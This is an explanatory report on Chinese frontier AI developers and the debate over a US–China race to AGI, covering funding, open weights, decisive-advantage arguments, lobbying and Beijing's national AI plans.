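# Chinese frontier AI and the claim of a US–China AI race

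## What do people mean by an AI race with China?

Many people in both the United States and China see the two countries as racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Companies do most of the building. The most prominent American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese field is wider and includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Few people dispute that these companies compete, but people disagree about the race narrative, the larger claim that the two countries are competing to reach decisive AI first and that whatever slows one side lets the other win. Anyone who accepts that claim has a reason to object when a safety test delays an American model.

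### Training, compute and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and code through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts the material well. Further training rewards it for completing tasks. Running the finished model means computing a reply to each user request.

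Building the next model and serving customers of the current one both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips, so a developer short of compute has to divide it between them. In October 2026, DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours, a few days before it updated its current model. Some experts blamed a lack of computing resources, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

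A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. One example is PortBench, which appears in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI wrote PortBench and does not publish it, so it is a held-out benchmark, meaning that developers cannot train on its questions.

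Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere use it, but US agencies allege that Chinese companies distil American models without permission. Beijing rejects the charge.

### The Chinese developers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies, while in China dozens of firms produce competitive models. The Chinese firms' origins are also more unusual. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund's AI research unit, and he still owns about two thirds of it, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Researchers from Tsinghua University started Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. Xiaomi makes phones and electric cars, and AI can play a small part in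 its income. Phones and connected devices brought in 83.4 billion of its 107.2 billion yuan in third-quarter revenue, according to InfoCom's *Xiaomi* (2026).

The companies also own stakes in one another. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in a competitor, Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* lists the state-owned carrier China Mobile as another investor. China Mobile, China Telecom and Tencent have also invested in DeepSeek, according to the registry records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Both start-ups therefore have state money, but this is weak evidence of state direction, at least at DeepSeek, where the founder holds a majority stake.

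Chinese AI companies have raised money quickly, but their valuations can also fall quickly. Z.ai raised about $5 billion in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). CAISI had put its market value at $65 billion in July, but by 1 December it was around HK$185 billion, or some $24 billion, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026). Moonshot reached a valuation of about $50 billion in private funding, according to Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion*. ByteDance is much larger than both, with a valuation of $400 billion in The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that the company will invest up to $70 billion over three years to catch up with American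 laboratories.

Flagship models last a few months. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open-weight model on one widely used index when it came out in September (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek': Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro debuts as the top open weights model*). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came next (the-geek.ru, 2026, *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), and Z.ai followed a week later with GLM-5.4 (Mynavi News, 2026, *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か*). DeepSeek is between flagships. It announced in September that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send those users to the newer V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro arrives (DeepSeek, 2026).

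| Developer | Ownership | Funding | Flagship in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private; founder holds 67.4% | Latest round about 100bn yuan ($15bn); implied valuation $86bn | V4.1-Flash; open weights | The Straits Times, DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | Private; backers include Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile | Valuation about $50bn; Hong Kong listing expected in early 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; weights promised by 4 November | Kitson, the-geek.ru |
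| Z.ai | Public, Hong Kong, since January 2026 | About $5bn raised in September | GLM-5.4; weights to follow safety work | TechNode, Mynavi News |
| Alibaba | Public, New York and Hong Kong | The group's other businesses | Qwen4-Max; closed weights | Stan |
| ByteDance | Private | Valuation about $400bn; up to $70bn to invest over three years | Seed models, which power the Doubao chatbot | The Business Times, City News Service |
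| Xiaomi | Public, Hong Kong | Phones, devices and cars | MiMo-V2.6-Pro; open weights | InfoCom, Franzen |

### Why most of them give the weights away

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but it had to query the American models through cloud services.

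Chinese firms seem to give models away mostly for commercial reasons. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, describes that release as part of a wider attempt to win users driven away by rising American prices. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that cheap models get Chinese firms into developing economies now and can bring in revenue later, once local businesses depend on them. It also lists open-source platforms as one of the three prongs of China's national approach, so a company that publishes its weights is also acting in line with government strategy.

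Scarce compute may be another reason. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on their own chips. In the Chinese text of its V4.1-Flash announcement, DeepSeek (2026) promised to expand the model's deployment and invited anyone with about 2,000 graphics processors and suitable storage to get in touch. It did not say that it was short of chips, but the October outage suggests that it might have been.

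None of this commits a company to staying open. Earlier Qwen flagships had open weights, but Qwen4-Max does not. Alibaba will release open weights only for the smaller Qwen4 models, which, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, lets it keep the flagship proprietary while maintaining its open platform.

### Five claims in one story

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. With that term in hand, the race narrative comes apart into five claims:

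1. Chinese models are close behind American ones.
2. China's government is trying to reach AGI first.
3. Whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage.
4. China would not slow down if the United States did.
5. Therefore precautions cost the United States its lead.

People can roughly measure how close Chinese and American models are. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as an American model six months older. But ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming reportedly told his staff not to expect technical parity with the top American laboratories before 2029 or 2030. Any single measurement also goes out of date quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

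Chinese AI companies may have different goals from Beijing's. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal, as The Straits Times reports in *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors that he was pursuing it too, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The government may still care more about putting AI into factories, which is how CSIS reads its policy.

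The claim about lasting advantage is about the technology rather than China in particular. It is that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. This is in tension with the claim that Chinese models are close. If a follower can keep catching up within months, then being first has so far given a lead of only months. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times why catching up may take less compute: American laboratories use the compute needed to advance the frontier, and Chinese developers can learn from the results. A believer in the race can answer that AGI would be different, because a system that speeds up AI research, or cripples a rival's, could turn a few months into a permanent lead. Past gaps cannot settle that, because they all come from models that were not AGI.

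Whether China would slow down is hypothetical, and "China" here means a government and dozens of companies. Gul points out that one or two Chinese firms could make serious mistakes without China losing its place at the frontier. Voluntary restraint by a few firms would therefore not amount to a Chinese slowdown. The state would have to impose one, and it has some motive to do so. The Korea Times quotes Chen Yixin, the head of the state security ministry, on AI as a potential threat to China's political and ideological security, but notes that Chinese leaders also want faster development. The race narrative tends to leave out the possibility that slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too, whatever they intended, if they rely on American models to catch up.

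Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion about precautions does not follow without estimates of how long the lead is and how much delay each precaution causes. If the lead is six months and the rival never pauses, a two-week test before release leaves five and a half months, while an eight-month halt loses the lead. Some precautions, such as guarding a model's weights against theft, may lengthen the lead.

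In an invented example, a senator moves from a measurement to a policy in two sentences: "Chinese models are six months behind ours. We cannot afford a law that makes our companies test for three months." The audience can check the measurement, but the policy rests on four further assumptions. The senator has assumed that Beijing is pursuing the same goal, that whoever reaches it first will keep the advantage, that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones tested, and that a three-month lead is not enough. The senator argues for none of these, yet a listener who accepts the measurement may feel that the policy follows from it. A colleague could start from the same six months and conclude that there is plenty of time to test.

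Real speakers pack these claims into even fewer words. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, in remarks quoted by The Korea Times. He asserted that winning brings a lasting advantage and assumed that AI is something a country can win.

### Other contests with the same name

People also use "AI race" to mean the spread of AI through the economy. Which country leads depends on the data, and CSIS cites three sources with different results. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A 2025 McKinsey survey showed the two regions level. Microsoft figures from 2025 show that 26.3 percent of working-age people used AI in the United States and 15.4 percent in China, though China still had more than twice as many users because its population is so much larger. China also had about five times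 as many factory robots in operation as the United States in 2024. A country could win this contest with models a year behind the frontier, and several commentators cited by CSIS think it is the contest worth winning.

The US and China are commercial rivals in selling chips and models abroad, each wanting other countries to build on its products. Chinese models are doing well, with Alibaba's Qwen the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their debut. Popularity reflects price and availability as well as ability, so such figures don't prove that China has caught up, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Chinese models also have American customers, including Airbnb, which relies on Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS.

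In the military version of the race, armed forces compete to use AI in surveillance, targeting or logistics. Success depends heavily on procurement and training, and a model well short of the frontier may be good enough for many of these jobs. Hacking is probably the military use most closely tied to the race for the strongest model, since the skill that lets a general-purpose model repair software also helps it find flaws. Chen named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that make such flaws easier to find and turn into weapons.

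## Who made the case that there is a race, and why?

American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that put the new contest on a par with the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from May 2026, traces the idea from then on. The early arguments were mostly military and commercial. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A year later the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

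In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, responded to worries about Chinese AI by calling for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Many of the commission's members came from the industry. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was later among the officials behind the October 2022 chip export controls, according to WIRED reporting cited by Transformer.

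OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after those controls, and AGI became central to the argument. People in policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. In January 2025, reporters at Axios wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China.

### A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

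Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made the AGI version of the argument much earlier. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme on the scale of the American effort to build the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. When officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Landymore's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*.

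*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the whole thing up, but the official's quoted words don't establish that. Altman asked for billions of dollars based on a claim he could not source, though he may have believed a rumour.

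The New Yorker also reported that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, considered starting a contest between governments that same year. Under what staff called the "countries plan", the company would play powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by having them bid for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because not funding it becomes dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit.

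### What the documents of 2024 and 2025 asked for

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay in which he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the survival of the free world depended on building it before the Chinese Communist Party did. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run such an effort, credits him with bringing the old Silicon Valley idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) into the mainstream. Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, similar to the project Altman had attributed to China in 2017.

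Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a different proposal in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. Allied democracies would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they liberalised, and use AI-enhanced armed forces to confront those that refused.

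In its 2025 submission to the White House for the forthcoming AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked the country in support of every proposal. Some of these requests have less to do with a race than others. Government use of AI, for example, has little effect on who builds AGI first, whereas denying a rival chips affects it directly.

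People can want the US to stay ahead of China without supporting a race to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, says the dominant view in American politics is that the US should keep a general technological advantage, and treats a race to superintelligence as a separate and more contested policy. By contrast, Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that winner-takes-all thinking had taken hold among Washington's policymakers and most of its think tanks.

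### From a small lead to lasting dominance

The case for racing to AGI depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the argument from the writings of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others. It runs in four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer waits for human researchers.
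2. The developer that gets there first improves its models faster than its rivals can, and a small lead grows.
3. The leader's country uses those models to invent and mass-produce new weapons, or to outgrow every other economy.
4. It uses its superiority to stop all rival AI programmes, by threat or by force, and its position becomes permanent.

There is already some evidence for automated AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing, accept in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that its early stages may be visible in how much engineering AI coding agents now do. It is harder to say how far it will go, because automated researchers still need chips to run experiments, and data-centre capacity may limit how many ideas they can test. Believers answer that AI will also design better chips and speed up their production. Sceptics reply that procurement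 and production take time however good the ideas are.

As a hypothetical example of a growing lead, suppose a developer is six months ahead when its models take over AI research and make its progress four times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made what used to be two years of progress. If the rival then speeds up in the same way, it stays six months behind, but those six months now contain four times as much progress. The gap in time widens only if the rival cannot match the leader's speedup, for example because it has too few chips, and it narrows if the rival copies or steals the leader's work.

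The leader therefore has to do something decisive within those months. Aschenbrenner thought this was possible because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Alvin Graylin doubts that any such gap would stay open. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, he estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington kept tightening its chip controls. CAISI estimated a longer gap of six months for GLM-5.2.

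Past gaps may also be a poor guide because followers have been able to study models that the leaders sell to the public, but a company expecting a decisive advantage could keep its best model to itself. Theft would then matter much more. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and Graylin considers software and know-how almost impossible to secure.

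Turning better models into military dominance is harder still, because China has nuclear weapons and the leader would need a way to prevent retaliation. Amadori and colleagues list methods that believers propose, including missile defences that could stop a nuclear strike, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to hit back, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Graylin points to delays in the leader's own military. The American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work, and it reportedly planned its recent operations in Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. A six-month lead could therefore end before the new model was certified. A government that thought it could win might skip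 certification, but it would then be attacking a nuclear power with an untested system.

The economic route avoids that problem, but it depends on the leader keeping the gains to itself. So far, competitors have quickly matched one another's models. According to Graylin, Chinese models from early 2026 came within a few percent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

Permanent dominance would also require the leader to be willing to coerce everyone else. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet bomb programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. The leader would have to control its own AI too. Amadori and colleagues think that people who expect dominance differ from those who expect extinction mainly in their confidence that this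 control is possible, since both groups predict similarly powerful systems. They add that a small group in charge of such a system could seize power at home, in which case an American victory might not be a democratic one.

Someone who gave each of the four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance of being right. That is well below the confidence of its best-known advocates, but still far too high for a government to ignore.

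### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the race narrative. In a passage of his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader consolidate its position indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is racing to get there first. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, that there is no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that government policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears that the race narrative could start a real race if China responds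 to it.

"When the chips are down", a study he and three co-authors released in April 2026, examines who promoted the narrative. Much of Transformer's history is based on this study. One of the co-authors wrote that article and another edits Transformer, so the article cannot independently confirm the study's findings.

They compare what companies said about China with what those companies asked for and received. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was heavily outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Zuckerberg warned senators about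 Chinese competitors two years after jogging around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government.

All this is good evidence that the narrative is profitable, but weaker evidence that it caused the spending, because the Pentagon had other reasons to buy AI in those years. It is weaker still as evidence that the narrative's advocates are insincere. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would have bought the same shares, so the fund doesn't show that he wrote the essay to talk up his own investments. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are true believers. To show bad faith, a critic would need something like a private remark that contradicts the public one, or a claim that someone kept repeating after learning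 that it was false. The closest thing on record is Altman's 2017 exchange with the intelligence officials, which is evidence only about him.

Nor does a speaker's interest make a claim false. Nvidia would gain from selling chips to China whether or not chip controls work.

### The security case

People who fear a Chinese lead on security grounds can accept most of what Ó hÉigeartaigh says about Beijing's present plans and still worry, because plans can change in a month, while data centres and chip factories take years to build. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to be a formidable opponent "if and when" it mobilised. On this view, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese AGI project will get it too late to respond. It also does little to reassure them that private companies build China's models. Graylin, a critic of the race narrative, acknowledges that the Chinese state can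 direct those companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, and that American officials may have intelligence the public has not seen.

Amodei adds that China could gain an advantage merely by matching US AI. In an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that China could then probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of the technology, and with its industrial base might take the lead in everything else too. This argument assumes only that a rival is good at turning technology into weapons. Most objections to decisive advantage don't refute it, because it doesn't depend on runaway AI research or a race to AGI.

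Believers also think it would be worse to miss a real race than to prepare for one that never comes. Needless preparation would waste a great deal of money, but failing to prepare could leave the United States facing an authoritarian power with a lasting advantage and no second chance. Anyone who takes the 24 percent seriously should find this argument hard to dismiss.

It is a strong argument for guarding model weights and keeping some lead, but a much weaker one for maximum speed, because acting on a false alarm could do more harm than wasting money. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win, that the winner might not be the United States, and that a race makes both war and loss of control over AI more likely. If China is not yet racing, it might also start in response to an American sprint. The fear of coming second can then become self-sustaining. A Lowy Institute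 article calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

Some who want to win the race also want it to end in a negotiated agreement. Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of superintelligence. The critics want to negotiate now, before either side is desperate. They disagree with Aschenbrenner partly about when China would have most reason to agree.

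### Opposite policies from the same race

American AI companies want incompatible policies, which suggests that the race narrative is not simply a cover for the industry's interests. Anthropic supports tight limits on chip sales to China, where its competitors need the chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processor to China in return for a 25 percent fee. Many critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, said he was "selling out" national security, as Babic and Wong (2026) recount in Fortune.

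The two companies mean different things by winning. If winning means reaching AGI first, every advanced chip sold to China helps China. Several of Trump's advisers do not believe that AGI is close, and Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea that it is imminent a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, the United States wins if the world runs on American chips and software. By that definition, selling to China helps the United States. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change of emphasis to technology companies' need for customers abroad, after they had made about as much money as they could under the hardware controls.

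Transformer describes the positions of several other companies. The gains in the last column follow from what each company does for a living.

| Who | What winning means | What they ask for | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Democracies build powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls | Chinese rivals with less compute |
| Nvidia | The world uses American technology | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Sales |
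| OpenAI | American-led AI prevails over Chinese AI | More data centres, more government use, looser copyright limits | Compute, customers and training data |
| Scale AI and Palantir | The US military adopts AI fastest | A bigger Pentagon AI budget | Defence contracts |
| Meta, through the American Edge Project | American companies stay ahead | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules to follow |

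In each row, the policy suits the company. That is a reason to examine every argument carefully, including Anthropic's, but it does not show which is right. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, both have money at stake in the dispute over chip sales, and they cannot both be right.

### Who pays for the argument, on both sides

Much of the recent money has gone into fighting regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that a state AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the firm and Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry. It promises to oppose policies that help China to "gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two such funds and pays for the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements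 about the race in 2025. Before the current boom, the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* had described companies and security officials using the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules.

The critics have backers and histories too. Graylin says openly that he spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, a career that depended on free trade between the two countries. That experience gives him knowledge most Washington analysts lack, and perhaps a preference for open markets.

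The most influential funder in this debate may be Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. It paid for work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which helped to build the case for containing China and are two of the institutions that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's approach. It also helped to fund a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which calls the case for containing China overstated, and it supports the journalism centre where the writer of Transformer's history holds a residency, as the article discloses.

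## Is the Chinese government trying to reach AGI first?

Public evidence up to late 2026 mostly suggests that the Chinese government is not trying to build AGI before the United States, though it has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017. None of its main AI plans sets a target for AGI, and outside researchers have found no state programme to build it. But official interest in AGI has grown, and nobody can rule out a secret programme.

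### What three national plans ask for

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) alarmed Washington. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" in AI, but the goals it set deadlines for were largely industrial. The core AI industry was to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and AI was to be used in factories, hospitals, cities and national defence. The goals included breakthroughs in "brain-inspired" and "autonomous" intelligence, but not AGI. The State Council also admitted that China was behind developed countries in several areas, including high-end chips.

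The AI+ Initiative is even more concerned with applications. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a main target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. Officials are to bring AI into crop breeding, elder care, public tenders and many other areas. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the initiative. But the State Council also promised support for new model architectures, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which would help anyone trying to build AGI.

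The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, mentions AGI in part of one sentence. The plan encourages work on AI agents and robotics "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by a project on Chinese legal reform. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan takes the difference to mean that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal rather than a pressing one.

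The planners wrote about chips with much more urgency. They promised "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in a list of technologies that starts with integrated circuits. AI and quantum technology are not on that list. They come in the next section of the plan, in less urgent language, although MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents the measures as support for China's bid to lead in both fields. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, points out that the previous five-year plan came before the American chip controls, and he finds that the new one puts much more emphasis on security and self-reliance. Chinese-made chips would help a later attempt at AGI, but they would also help a country that only wanted to keep its factories and cloud services running.

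### The Chinese term for AGI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), so it can mean either AGI or simply AI that handles many kinds of task. For the same phrase in the five-year plan, EUCLERA's translators wrote "general AI", Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence" and Costigan wrote "general-purpose AI". A blog post used the strongest reading in its headline, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

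This matters because general-purpose AI already exists. A chatbot that can translate a letter and then debug a program is general-purpose, but few people would say that it matches humans at most cognitive tasks. An official who calls for more 通用人工智能 might only want more chatbots. After the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, the Party newspaper People's Daily explained it as the opposite of specialised AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also chose "general purpose AI" when it translated *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* by Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CSET based this choice on how Chinese writers usually use the term.

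In the five-year plan, though, the context suggests that "general AI" means something closer to AGI. The next sentence promotes "general-purpose large language models", which Chinese companies already sell. If the planners think the country still has to look for pathways to general AI, they presumably mean something more advanced than those models, although they don't define it.

### The case that the state is not racing

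Chinese planners tend to write about AI as a technology to use widely. In People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can benefit greatly from electricity without having invented it. Officials who see AI this way have less reason to worry about who builds AGI first and more reason to worry about whether Chinese factories adopt AI.

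The government's handling of computing power also suggests that it is not trying to reach AGI first. Transformer considers centralised compute necessary for any serious state-led effort to build AGI as Silicon Valley understands it, and reports no concerted attempt by the government to centralise it. The five-year plan does include a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres. Local governments had been building data centres with little regard for demand. By one official think tank's measure of utilisation, only about 28 percent of Chinese organisations' computing potential runs through the cloud, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

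Schaefer blames this low rate of cloud use on state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own small data centres. She describes a government trying to get more out of scattered chips. A state AGI programme would more likely take the best chips from their many users and give them to one developer.

State money is also spread widely. According to CSIS, Chinese industrial policy often subsidises whole sectors rather than chosen companies, and 80 percent of the competition for support takes place at the local level. The five-year plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, put money, scientists and decisions under one authority.

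Many of Beijing's advisers doubt that AGI is close. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that most influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believe that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

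People who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI may still think AGI is achievable. Zhu, for example, runs an institute devoted to general AI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes general AI as a key strategic goal of research in both countries and recommends that Washington also fund alternatives to language models. The five-year plan lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain-science projects. China could therefore be pursuing AGI by a route that American analysts are likely to overlook because they mostly watch language models and chips.

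### The case that it is racing, or soon may be

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces official interest in AGI back to the 2017 plan's treatment of "generalizable" intelligence, and argues that state institutions, elite laboratories and companies now work together under a "new national system". That system exists, and the 15th Five-Year Plan promises to improve it, but the same chapter also covers nuclear fusion, new medicines and deep-sea exploration. The system is good evidence that Beijing can mobilise laboratories and companies for a national goal, but much weaker evidence that the goal is AGI.

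Supporters of this view can also point out that the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese executives would be unlikely to keep advertising a goal that the government opposed, so these statements show that Beijing tolerates the goal, but not that Beijing shares it. Executives also have their own reasons to talk about AGI, since doing so helps them attract investors and researchers.

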